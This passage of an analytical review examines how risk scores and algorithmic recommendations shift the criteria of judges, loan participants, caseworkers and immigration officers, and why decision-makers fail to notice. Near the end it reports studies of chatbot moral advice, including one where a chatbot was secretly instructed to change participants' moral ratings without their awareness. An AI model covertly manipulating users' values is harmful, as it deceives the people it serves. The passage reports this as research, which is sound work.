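With a tool, judges are more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high scores than they would be without one. Perceived risk roughly follows the score, so the curve of detention against perceived risk should be steeper with the tool, as it was in the pretrial result. The curves with and without the tool should cross where the advice switches, near the decision-maker's own threshold. Without the tool, a typical participant detained half of the defendants they saw as having about a 46% risk, and the fitted pretrial curves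 crossed at about 42%.

The loan result goes against this mechanism. Unaided participants didn't reject half of the applicants until perceived risk reached 69%, and nearly all the risk estimates made with scores were at 46% or below. By the participants' own standards, almost every score amounted to advice to approve, so rejections at a given perceived risk should have fallen, but they roughly doubled. If only the extra cost of a bad loan mattered, and it grew with the score, rejections would at least rise. But to double H at a score of 20%, the full extra cost would have to be five times the harm of the default itself. It would then multiply H by 3.5 at a score of 50%, where the data still show a factor of about two. Participants may, however, have judged the scores by a stricter standard, such as what they imagined a bank would accept.

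An explicit recommendation removes that guesswork. An underwriter who sees "Refer" knows which decision the agency regards as safe, while a judge who sees a 4 has to decide how to respond to it, unless her court's matrix already specifies a response. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation derived from a score gives no new information to an official who can already see the full score, so it can only distort her decision. For the same reason, they consider withholding some scores in borderline cases.

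Their paper is theoretical, and the experiments they cite in support mostly don't separate beliefs from preferences. For example, people follow advice more closely when they see it before forming their own view, but that could be because the advice changes their estimate. They do cite Albright's study of bail decisions as isolating the effect of a recommendation and showing that it changes how judges weigh risks.

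The distortion also need not be harmful. McLaughlin and Spiess initially assume that the official and the tool's designer agree about J and H, but they may not. If a judge gives liberty far less weight than the law does, a penalty for departing from a recommendation to release would bring her decisions closer to the law.

### Who gets the blame

The extra penalties may come from other people rather than from the judge's own dislike of losses. McLaughlin and Spiess note that bad outcomes invite scrutiny, and that a decision looks worse in hindsight if a tool advised against it. A hiring manager can more easily explain hiring someone who fails if every assessment was positive. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice.

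This kind of scrutiny falls mostly on lenient errors. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but not when she detains one who would have come to court, because nobody observes what he would have done. The same is true when a loan manager rejects an applicant who would have repaid. D should therefore be much larger than E, which suggests that scores make officials harsher.

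But an official can also face blame when she has no tool, and a score can reduce that blame. Suppose that a judge with J at 40 and H at 60 adds 40 to the weight she gives any bad release because she expects criticism. Her threshold is 40 / 140, or about 29%, well below the 40% from J and H alone. She can defend a release by pointing to a low score, and if that removes the expected criticism entirely, her threshold returns to 40%. If a high score raises the expected criticism to 100, her threshold falls to 20%. She would therefore release a defendant she sees as a 35% risk if his score is low, but jail him if it is high or if there is no score.

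Whether detention rises or falls overall then depends on how many defendants have high scores and how many have low ones. In a court where most scores are low, blame could make judges more lenient and bring them closer to the balance they would strike without scrutiny. Risk scores therefore need not make judges harsher, contrary to some warnings.

If decision makers fear blame, their decisions should change sharply at the score where an agency or a newspaper draws the line between low and high risk. A tool that recommends an action has that line built in. When a tool gives only a percentage, critics have to agree on what counts as high, so a judge who released a defendant with a 45% score can defend herself more easily than one who released a defendant labeled "high-risk" or overrode advice to detain.

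Some offices also burden officials who depart from a recommendation, whatever the outcome, for instance by requiring a written explanation. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this burden as a flat penalty, d, which changes the threshold to (J − d) / (J + H) after a recommendation to detain and (J + d) / (J + H) after one to release. If d is 15, the thresholds are 25% and 55%. An official who fears only blame will overrule advice she knows is wrong, because no bad outcome can follow, but one who faces a large enough flat penalty will follow it anyway.

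None of this can explain the 2021 results. Nobody audited the participants, criticised them or made them justify an override.

### Experiments that would separate the mechanisms

Green and Chen compared showing people a bare percentage with showing them no score. That comparison can show that people's criterion changed but not why, and Green and Chen don't claim otherwise. Attention to danger and loss framing are both consistent with the loan curve. The pretrial curve is consistent with participants treating the score as an implied recommendation, but also with scores merely making participants agree more about each defendant's risk. The main mechanism may well have differed between the two settings.

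The researchers could examine this question a little further with the data they already have. Their regression fits a smooth line, so a jump at a cut-off would appear as a steeper slope. But the tools showed risk in steps of ten points, so they could compare defendants with similar perceived risk on either side of each step. A sudden rise in detention between a displayed 40% and a displayed 50% would suggest that participants were reading advice into the number. An even rise across all the steps would point to a gradual effect or to greater agreement.

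Identifying the cause of the loan result would need new groups of participants, each seeing a different display:

| Change to the display | Mechanism under test | Expected result if the mechanism is at work |
|---|---|---|
| A line on each loan warning that borrowers can default, with no score | Attention to danger | Rejections rise although nobody sees a number |
| "80% likely to repay" instead of "20% likely to default" | Loss framing | The loan curve falls back towards the one without scores |
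| A second percentage, such as the share of rejected applicants who never repair their homes | Quantification | The score loses some of its influence |
| "Reject" beside every score of 30% or more | Recommendation as reference point | Rejections jump at 30% at the same perceived risk |
| Notice that a panel will question anyone whose borrower defaults | Blame | Rejections rise for high scores and may fall for low ones |

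Each group would need its own predictors, because a new display could also change estimates of risk. A "Reject" label is likely to make an applicant look riskier, and only a comparison at equal perceived risk would show whether the label has any other effect.

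## Whether judges, loan officers and caseworkers change in the same way

The laypeople's decisions in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment didn't affect real defendants or loan applicants. Several teams have studied officials making real decisions, some of them in randomised trials. These field studies can usually show whether decisions changed when courts or agencies introduced a tool, but most can't show whether the officials' criterion changed, because courts and agencies don't record how risky each person seemed to the official.

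Researchers also cannot infer a decision-maker's risk estimate from the decision alone. A judge may jail someone because they seem dangerous or because the offence is serious. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

Researchers often plot decisions against risk scores instead of perceived risk, because they have the scores, and the resulting curve is easy to misread. Suppose a judge sees two defendants as 40% risks, and a tool then rates one at 20% and the other at 60%. She moves halfway towards each score, to 30% and 50%. On the line that Green and Chen fitted to participants without scores, each defendant's chance of detention was 42% before, and the chances are now 28% and 56%. Plotted against the score, her detention rate was flat and now rises steeply, though she detains as many people as before and her criterion hasn't changed. The steeper pretrial curve in Green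 and Chen's 2021 experiment pointed to a criterion effect only because they plotted decisions against perceived risk.

### A hotline that investigated as many families as before

Call workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began to show them a score from 1 to 20 that indicates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. A statistical model computes the score from public records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the change on 11,802 reports in which the workers had a real choice.

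The workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but with the tool they investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. Among reports that the model put in its top band for risk of removal, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The total probably stayed steady because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. Under that limit, the total could not have risen even if workers had become much more afraid of missing a case of abuse.

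So the unchanged average hid opposite changes. But those changes look just like those of the imaginary judge above, who only revised her estimates. The rise in the top band may also come from a rule that workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one of those reports, which is a fixed penalty for disagreeing, of the kind McLaughlin and Spiess describe. Something else may also have changed between the two periods, although De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in the county's policies or in the calls it received around that time.

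Because of a software fault, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, and workers sometimes saw the wrong score. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They evidently used the caller's account and the family's records, which they still had. Researchers therefore can't assume that a professional's perceived risk matches the displayed score, just as Green and Chen couldn't assume this for laypeople.

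### Caseworkers who heeded the extremes

Transcripts of officials' discussions show how they perceive risk more directly than case files do. Douglas County, Colorado, randomly gave some teams of caseworkers access to a risk score from 1 to 20 when they met to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. Teams with access were told to discuss each report before looking up its score.

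When the score agreed with the team, the caseworkers noted it and moved on. When it disagreed, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that it relied too much on old history. They found scores in the middle of the scale of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a score of 8 didn't help a team that was unsure about a complicated report.

The caseworkers seem to have misread the scale. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being removed from home within two years, and even those with a 20 had only a 35% chance, so an 8 was fairly reassuring. The screen showed these percentages, but the caseworkers talked only about the number from 1 to 20. A team that dismissed an 8 failed to update its estimate of the risk, which is different from changing its criterion.

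Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two reports in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to drop an allegation of physical abuse, but after it saw a score of 16, a caseworker argued for taking the child's unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, a caseworker who saw a score of 20 said "I don't feel comfortable" with dropping an allegation of sexual abuse. Neither score gave any information about the incident itself. The caseworkers may have come to think that the child was in more danger, or they may have changed their criterion and become less willing to accept the same danger. The second caseworker's remark fits a change of criterion somewhat better, but it is one sentence from one meeting.

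The county's procedure may also have weakened the score's influence, because people follow advice less closely once they have formed their own view. In *Algorithms and Decision-making*, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) evaluated the county's full randomised trial. As Eiermann and colleagues describe the result, caseworkers with scores investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports and dropped low-risk reports about as often as before. They see this as suggestive evidence of risk aversion, perhaps from a fear of missing real abuse. But risk aversion in Green and Chen's sense would mean more investigations at every level of perceived risk.

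Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found the same lopsided pattern in Northampton County. In their randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months, supervisors in one group received a score along with the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest.

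The lack of change at the low end of the scale is only weak evidence of extra caution. A tool that only improved estimates might be expected to change decisions at both ends, but caseworkers who already leave most low-risk families alone have few of those decisions left to change. Better outcomes don't show whether caseworkers became more cautious either. Baron and colleagues found fewer later reports of maltreatment, and Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found fewer hospitalisations for maltreatment in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. These gains could come from more accurate estimates or from greater caution at the same estimates, since removing more children from dangerous homes also prevents injuries.

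### A randomised trial with almost no change

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that they believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores in real court decisions. A clerk numbered cases in the order they came in. If the last digit was even, the judge at the first hearing received a printout with the defendant's PSA scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. If it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

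The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. The first results cover 1,891 cases, and the published counts give these rates of cash bail:

| | No printout | Printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (400 cases) | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 points |
| Men (1,491 cases) | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.9 points |
| All (1,891 cases) | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 points |

The overall change is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 3.9 points either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered. It would have detected a large shift, but probably not one as small as the 2.4-point fall in detention in the 2021 experiment.

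The design could also miss a criterion effect of any size if the effect carries over from one case to the next. Court staff assigned the printouts by case, so a judge would see even-numbered defendants with scores and odd-numbered defendants without them on the same day. If reading the scores makes the judge think more about risk in general, it will affect decisions about both groups, and the groups will look alike. Green and Chen avoided this problem by never showing scores to participants in their comparison groups.

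The results for women and men in the table moved in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues suggest that the printout may have made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. They call this suggestive, and the evidence is no stronger than that. The margins of error are about 7.6 points for women and 4.5 for men, so either change could be chance. Even if a tool had no effect on anyone, the results for two groups would move in opposite directions about half the time.

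A prediction effect and a criterion effect could also cancel out. In the simulated loan decisions, better estimates alone cut rejections by about 7 points and the new criterion added about 8, for a net change of one point. Similar offsetting could explain the 0.4-point difference in Dane County, with effects of −3 and +3.4 or −10 and +10.4, but so could a trivial criterion effect with no prediction effect. The total fits each of these combinations equally well, so it isn't evidence for any one of them. If critics treat a null result as a sign of hidden effects, no trial could contradict their theory.

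Both effects may also be small because a judge who already reads the police account and hears from both lawyers may learn almost nothing from a printout. There would then be no prediction effect for a criterion effect to cancel. To test this, the county would need to have judges read the same files and estimate the risk, some with the printout and some without, as the predictors did in the 2021 experiment.

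Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2025. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, and the printout did not significantly change their rate of errors about reoffending. The 70% figure may overstate the printout's influence, because a judge who ignored it would often agree with it too. If the judge and the tool each independently chose cash bail for a quarter of defendants, they would agree in 62.5% of cases.

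### Judges who go their own way

Some tools have no effect because nobody uses them. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some described it as "useless" or "a non-thing". After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a small box suggesting that the judge seek more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, so the judges never saw a score. A null result from such a court is evidence about the display, but it is little evidence of how scores affect people who read them.

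Virginia introduced a risk-scoring tool in 2003 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of the tool's effects by Stevenson and Doleac. The study found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants even when their scores were high, and they used the scores less over time. Pruss adds that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool.

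Youth raises a defendant's predicted risk, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges seem to have kept to this value, which the tool left out, when they spared young defendants with high scores. That is the reverse of what critics of risk scores fear. The sentences don't prove it, because the judges may simply have thought that the tool exaggerated young people's risk. Judges also used the scores less over time, which suggests that the responses in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, where participants made 30 decisions each, may not last for years.

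A bail reform in Kentucky set a recommended default based on the risk score, and Albright found that judges overrode it with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. According to Pruss, the reform widened racial disparities in release and didn't increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in whiter counties complied with the tool more. These results show that officials use recommendations selectively, but not whether the judges who overrode a lenient recommendation thought the defendant was riskier than his score implied or put a lower value on his liberty. Eiermann and colleagues cite Stevenson's 2018 study, also of Kentucky, among those showing uneven, modest or insignificant effects.

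Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied whether overrides improve on the tool by comparing judges who receive cases at random and modeling each judge's decisions with machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. This is good evidence about judges' skill in prediction, but even here the two explanations are hard to separate. A judge who jails people from other states may overestimate their risk, or may consider a missed hearing worse when the defendant is harder to bring back.

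Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such studies that the tools have at most modest effects, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. Their review is right to lean on the Dane County trial, since the observational evidence is weak. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found lower incarceration where courts used a tool, with an odds ratio of 0.63. In a court that jails 40% of defendants, that would mean a sizable fall, to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review also covers mostly American courts and a handful of tools.

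### A criterion changed inside the tool

The clearest effect in the field comes from immigration detention, where the agency changed the tool itself. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decide whether to detain or release noncitizens, and like bail judges they consider flight risk and danger. Until 5 June 2017, their software tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

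*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date. The comparison assumes that the people officers assessed just before the change were much like those they assessed just after it. The share released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers could have kept releasing the same people by overriding the tool, but they overrode it only slightly more than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

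A recommendation that is the same for nine people in ten gives an officer little information about any one of them, so officers who were using it only as evidence should have begun to discount it. They largely didn't, which suggests they treated it as an instruction, or at least as the safe choice. But ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman can't separate the effects of the two changes, so some of the fall may be a prediction effect.

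Judges are far less likely than ICE officers to follow a tool's harsher recommendations. Hausman notes that Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. ICE officers rejected well over half of their tool's release recommendations before it stopped making them, but they virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. Judges are independent and ICE officers answer to supervisors, but this may not fully explain the difference, since Albright found that judges also responded strongly when an algorithm's recommendations changed.

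In the terms of the threshold formula, ICE moved the tool's threshold so low that no level of risk justified a recommendation to release. The agency made this change of criterion in its software on a known date, and an officer could have carried it out without any view on how to balance liberty against flight risk. Green and Chen describe a change in the person reading the score. The tool stays the same, nobody chooses a new threshold, and the direction of the change can differ from one kind of decision to another, as it did between defendants and borrowers.

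Many tools have a built-in criterion for weighing possible outcomes, even when nobody has tampered with them. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations in Dane County may be unnecessarily severe unless the county considers missed hearings and new crimes sufficiently harmful. A judge who follows such a recommendation applies someone else's view of how harmful those outcomes are, whether or not her own view has changed.

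### How far the lay results carry over

Judges share some biases with laypeople. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that professional judges have shown anchoring, framing effects and confirmation bias in experiments with written cases. The 340 judges in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment also responded to risk information in opposite ways depending on whether the defendant was poor.

Judges' unaided decisions also leave plenty of room for a score to make them more sensitive to risk. The review describes work by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared pretrial release decisions with the predictions of a well-calibrated algorithm. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew them from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. The law in that jurisdiction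 required judges to consider only flight and rearrest, so other aims can't easily justify the pattern. Making such judges more sensitive to risk would change many decisions, though the change might come from better estimates of risk rather than from giving it more weight.

Working officials may change less, because they know much more about a case than a participant who reads seven facts on a screen. The score was a large part of the information Green and Chen's participants had, whereas a judge also hears from lawyers, reads police statements and sees how the defendant behaves. Officials' criteria also rest on legal standards and years of habit, while most laypeople have never had to decide how much default risk a public loan is worth. A criterion that someone has only just formed seems easier to shift.

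The difference matters most for loans. Only the loan result showed risk aversion, and none of the field studies above involved loan officers. Participants without scores greatly overestimated how often applicants default. A loan officer who sees repayment records every week would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a score would correct the officer's estimates less. That would leave less room for the gap Green and Chen found, where scores improved estimates but left rejections unchanged. The objection that participants didn't believe the percentages they entered would also no longer apply.

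But loan officers are hard to test for a different reason. American lenders have long used credit scores, and FHA lenders have used TOTAL's "Accept" and "Refer" since 2004, so any effect on their criterion may already have happened. If so, an experiment that adds another score to the file would find no effect, even if the first score had a large one.

College admissions officers, like loan officers, decide who gets a limited benefit. Lee and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that often disagreed, placing more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. A more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, so experts can evidently see a score without its value swaying their decisions much.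 However, the scores predicted admission rather than danger or loss. Every application also came with a score, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing any score at all changes how officers decide.

Professionals also differ in experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, reports that less-experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. At the same score, the senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation. The newer workers may have trusted the score's estimate more, or they may not have had a settled criterion of their own. Either way, the newest officials probably most resemble Green and Chen's participants, and call centres like these have high staff turnover.

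## Why decision-makers do not notice

An official who realised that a risk score had made her stricter could correct for it, or at least mention it. Green and Chen surveyed their participants after the last decision, and the answers suggest that people who had seen scores did not notice any such effect.

### The exit survey

Participants who saw risk scores when making decisions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who did not. The difference was 0.21 standard deviations in the pretrial setting (P = .003) and 0.23 in the loan setting (P = .001). If the answers followed a bell curve, nearly 60% of participants without scores expressed more support than the average participant with scores.

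Green and Chen also asked the deciders to divide 100 points, in steps of five, among four goals that a judge or a government loan agent might pursue:

| Goal | No score | Score | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrial** | | | |
| Incapacitation | 30.9 | 29.9 | .34 |
| Freedom | 25.8 | 26.7 | .37 |
| Deterrence | 20.0 | 19.1 | .25 |
| Rehabilitation | 23.4 | 24.4 | .29 |
| **Loans** | | | |
| Likelihood to pay | 41.0 | 39.3 | .21 |
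| Equity | 21.5 | 22.6 | .12 |
| Economic development | 19.6 | 19.3 | .62 |
| Neighbourhood stability | 17.9 | 18.8 | .20 |

Participants with scores gave slightly fewer points to the two goals closest to risk, incapacitation (keeping a dangerous person off the streets) and likelihood to pay, though none of the eight differences is statistically significant. Their confidence in their decisions also stayed about the same, within a tenth of a standard deviation.

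The samples were large enough to rule out a rise of much more than one point in the points participants gave to incapacitation or likelihood to pay, since the published P-values imply margins of error of about 2 and 2.7 points. If the points worked like the harms in the threshold formula, a change of criterion as large as the loan result should have produced a bigger rise. Participants without scores gave 41 points to repayment and 59 to everything else. Doubling the weight on a default roughly reproduces the loan curve, and it would raise repayment to 58 points (82 against 59, rescaled to total 100). Participants with scores gave repayment 39.

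### Principles and awareness

The points question was about how much a judge or loan agent *should* value each goal, which is a matter of principle. Someone who thinks public lending exists to help poor families will say so whether or not she has just turned several of them down, so her answer can be sincere and still be no evidence of how she decided.

The pretrial goals also fit the task badly. None of them covers returning to court, which is part of what the tool predicted. Deterrence and rehabilitation are aims of punishment, and these defendants are legally presumed innocent, yet participants who saw no scores gave those two goals 43 of their 100 points.

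The question about basing decisions on risk may have come closer to measuring whether participants noticed a change in their own decisions, but Green and Chen don't print its wording. Participants with scores had learned in the tutorial how accurate the tool was, and some may have concluded that risk is too hard to predict to base a decision on. Others may have wanted to show that they hadn't let software decide for them. Either motive would lower their stated support for basing decisions on risk, whether or not they had noticed a change.

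Scores may not have changed how people weighed risk. The pretrial curve could have steepened because scores made participants agree more, and the loan curve could have risen because predictors learned from the scores how to use the percentage scale. If so, there was no change to notice, and the survey answers of people with scores were accurate. The survey therefore can't help to establish the criterion effect, and a sceptic could count the unchanged answers as mild evidence against it.

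To measure whether people notice how a score affects their decisions, researchers would have to ask them what they would have done without it, then compare their answers with the decisions of people who had no score. Asking how many of the 30 loans they would have rejected unaided would not work, because participants rejected 6.9 loans on average with scores and 6.6 without them. Someone whose criterion had changed a great deal could correctly answer "about the same number" without having noticed the change.

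A question that tests whether people notice how scores affect their decisions has to hold perceived risk fixed. Green and Chen could have asked every participant, "If you were sure that an applicant had a 30% chance of default, would you reject the loan?" They could then have asked those who saw scores whether they would have rejected it had they never seen the tool. On the fitted curves, a typical participant rejects such an applicant about 19% of the time with scores and 9% without. If the participants who saw scores knew about this effect, about 19% of them would say yes to the first question and 9% to the second. If they had no idea, about 19% would say yes to both.

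### Nothing to compare with

The participants had little chance of noticing a change in what they weighed. Each decided all 30 cases either with scores or without, so none could compare her own decisions under both conditions. A judge whose court adopts a tool decides cases both before and after, but the defendants are different, and she probably doesn't remember the earlier cases well enough to compare.

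A criterion effect also changes the chance of a decision, and nobody can see a chance in a single case. Take a participant who judges 20 defendants she sees as 30% risks and 10 she sees as 60% risks. On the fitted pretrial curves, these are the detentions to expect:

| | No score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 defendants at 30% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 defendants at 60% | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Total | 12.6 | 12.3 |

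She detains about one fewer of the first group and one more of the second, so the total barely changes. Chance alone typically shifts the first count by two. To detect the change reliably in her own record, she would need roughly 730 defendants at 30% judged with scores and as many judged without them. Every decision will also have a sensible explanation, such as an earlier missed court date, so no particular detention will seem to result from the tool.

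The change in the estimate can also hide the change in the threshold. In the opening example, the judge's estimate and her threshold both fell by ten points, so the defendant is still five points above the threshold and the case seems as clear as before. She can notice that the tool rated him as safer than she had thought, but that feels like a push towards leniency. In the loan setting, the scores lowered perceived risk for nearly all applicants, so most participants could see the tool only reassuring them. That may be another reason they were less inclined to say that risk should determine the decision.

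Whether people notice a score's influence also depends on when they see it. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County discussed each report before they looked up its score, so when a score of 16 or 20 changed the outcome, everyone could see it. Green and Chen's participants read the score together with the rest of the profile, so they had no earlier decision to compare with the final one. But even the caseworkers could see only that the outcome had changed, not whether the score had changed their estimate or their criterion.

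### Guessing at causes

People are poor at reporting what influenced them, even when the influence is in plain view. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher-order thinking. They distinguished between people who do not know that an influence was present, people who do not know that they responded, and people who know both but miss the connection.

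Participants in the 2021 experiment knew that they had seen a score and knew which loans they had rejected, but they could still have missed the connection between the two. They could also have missed the response that matters here, a change in how much risk they would tolerate, because nobody ever asked them to state a threshold.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by asking whether a given cause would plausibly produce it, rather than by looking inward, and then report the answer as if they had observed it. The plausible theory about a risk score is that it informs an estimate of risk. A judge who applies this theory to herself will say that the score helped her judge how dangerous the defendant was and did not change her values. Supporters of the tools assume the same thing, but her testimony adds little to their case because she would say it whether or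 not it was true.

Psychologists disagree about how pessimistic to be about people's knowledge of their own reasons. Critics of one study behind this pessimism objected to its statistical tests, reanalysed it, and found that participants had some awareness of what had influenced them. They suggested that researchers study when people know their own reasons. Risk scores make this difficult, for the reasons above, but no experiment seems to have tested directly whether people know how a score influenced them.

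### Moral advice from ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment that asked people what they would have decided without a chatbot's advice. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got contradictory answers. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed one to each participant before asking for a judgment on a runaway trolley. In one version of the dilemma, a bystander can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, someone has to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Half of the versions of the advice named ChatGPT as the source, and half attributed the same words to a moral advisor.

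In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for sacrificing one person to save others approved of the sacrifice more often, whichever source the argument was attributed to. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes.

That figure doesn't show that anyone was wrong, because the advice changed only some people's minds, and the rest were right to say it hadn't changed theirs. The judgments participants thought they would have made without the advice are better evidence. Participants were randomly assigned to the advice they read, so without it the groups should have judged alike. If people could discount its influence, the groups' hypothetical judgments would have matched. They still differed according to the advice, and in three of the four comparisons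 the gap was no smaller than in their actual judgments. Participants discounted some of the effect only in the bridge dilemma, when the moral advisor was the source.

Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same way without the advice, so they expected advice to sway other people more than themselves. The study recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the source and the content of the advice. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, but people who remember the advice may differ from those who forget it, so the groups may be less alike than when they were randomly assigned.

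Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim that participants were unaware of a stronger kind of influence. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The evidence that participants were unaware is that they liked this chatbot, and found it convincing, about as much as a neutral one. This is as indirect as the 2021 survey, since a person can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. Participants' ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently. In the 2021 experiment, decisions changed but stated principles did not, so people's moral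 views can apparently change separately from the penalties they choose, and vice versa.

### Values after a conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested a chatbot that, unlike these, had instructions not to argue for a position. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, each setting a person's own interests against obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire that measures how much they value things like achievement, independence, tradition and care for others.

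For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help with the reasoning but never to recommend a decision or argue for a value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, the people who talked to a model shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift was similar for all three models and had disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

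Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the models on quality, trustworthiness and several other points, but not whether they had noticed a shift in their own priorities. The ratings didn't significantly predict who had shifted, so a favourable opinion of an AI system is a poor guide to whether it has affected someone's priorities. It is less certain that the models caused the shifts, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and people who think about a dilemma for longer may change their emphasis without a model's help.

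### How a bare score differs

Moral advice recommends an action, so a participant who reads that sacrificing one person is right knows what she would be disagreeing with. An official who sees a risk score of 30% can dispute the estimate, but the screen shows no view for her to reject about whether 30% is too high, or about liberty or public lending. A change in her criterion should therefore be harder to notice than the effect of advice, though the score may also influence her less.

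Chatbots also supply reasons, and it isn't clear how much the reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice moved people even when it came without an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, Venerina, Koch and colleagues divided 165 participants in Russia into four groups, two of which heard recorded answers to moral dilemmas in a synthetic voice presented as an AI system. The group that also heard a sentence or two of justification went along with the answers more than the group that heard only the answers. But even an answer without reasons is a recommendation, and the tools in the 2021 experiment made no recommendations. Rahman and colleagues' participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote, and a percentage gives people no words or ideas to reuse.

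Conversation also changed what people said they valued, but scores did not. The 2021 survey had about 400 decision-makers in each group, compared with 50 in Rahman and colleagues' study, so it would almost certainly have detected a shift of the same relative size. Either the scores changed decisions without changing the values people stated, or there was less change to find.

The shift after a conversation faded within one task, which took about six minutes. If a score's effect fades as quickly, an official filling in a questionnaire at the end of the month may honestly report the values she has always held. But each new file brings another score, so the effect could return every time she makes a decision.

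## Why oversight rules miss the change, and what would catch it

Courts and legislatures have written many rules for risk scores, most of which concern the score's quality or the official's freedom to disregard it. An official whose criterion has changed can comply with all of them, because none requires a record of how risky the person seemed to her when she decided.

### Two courts and a reform report

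The Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) concerned a 20-year-old who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had rated him high-risk based on his score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire about matters such as criminal history, work, family and friends. The trial judge mentioned the score twice while sentencing him to six years, two of them suspended.

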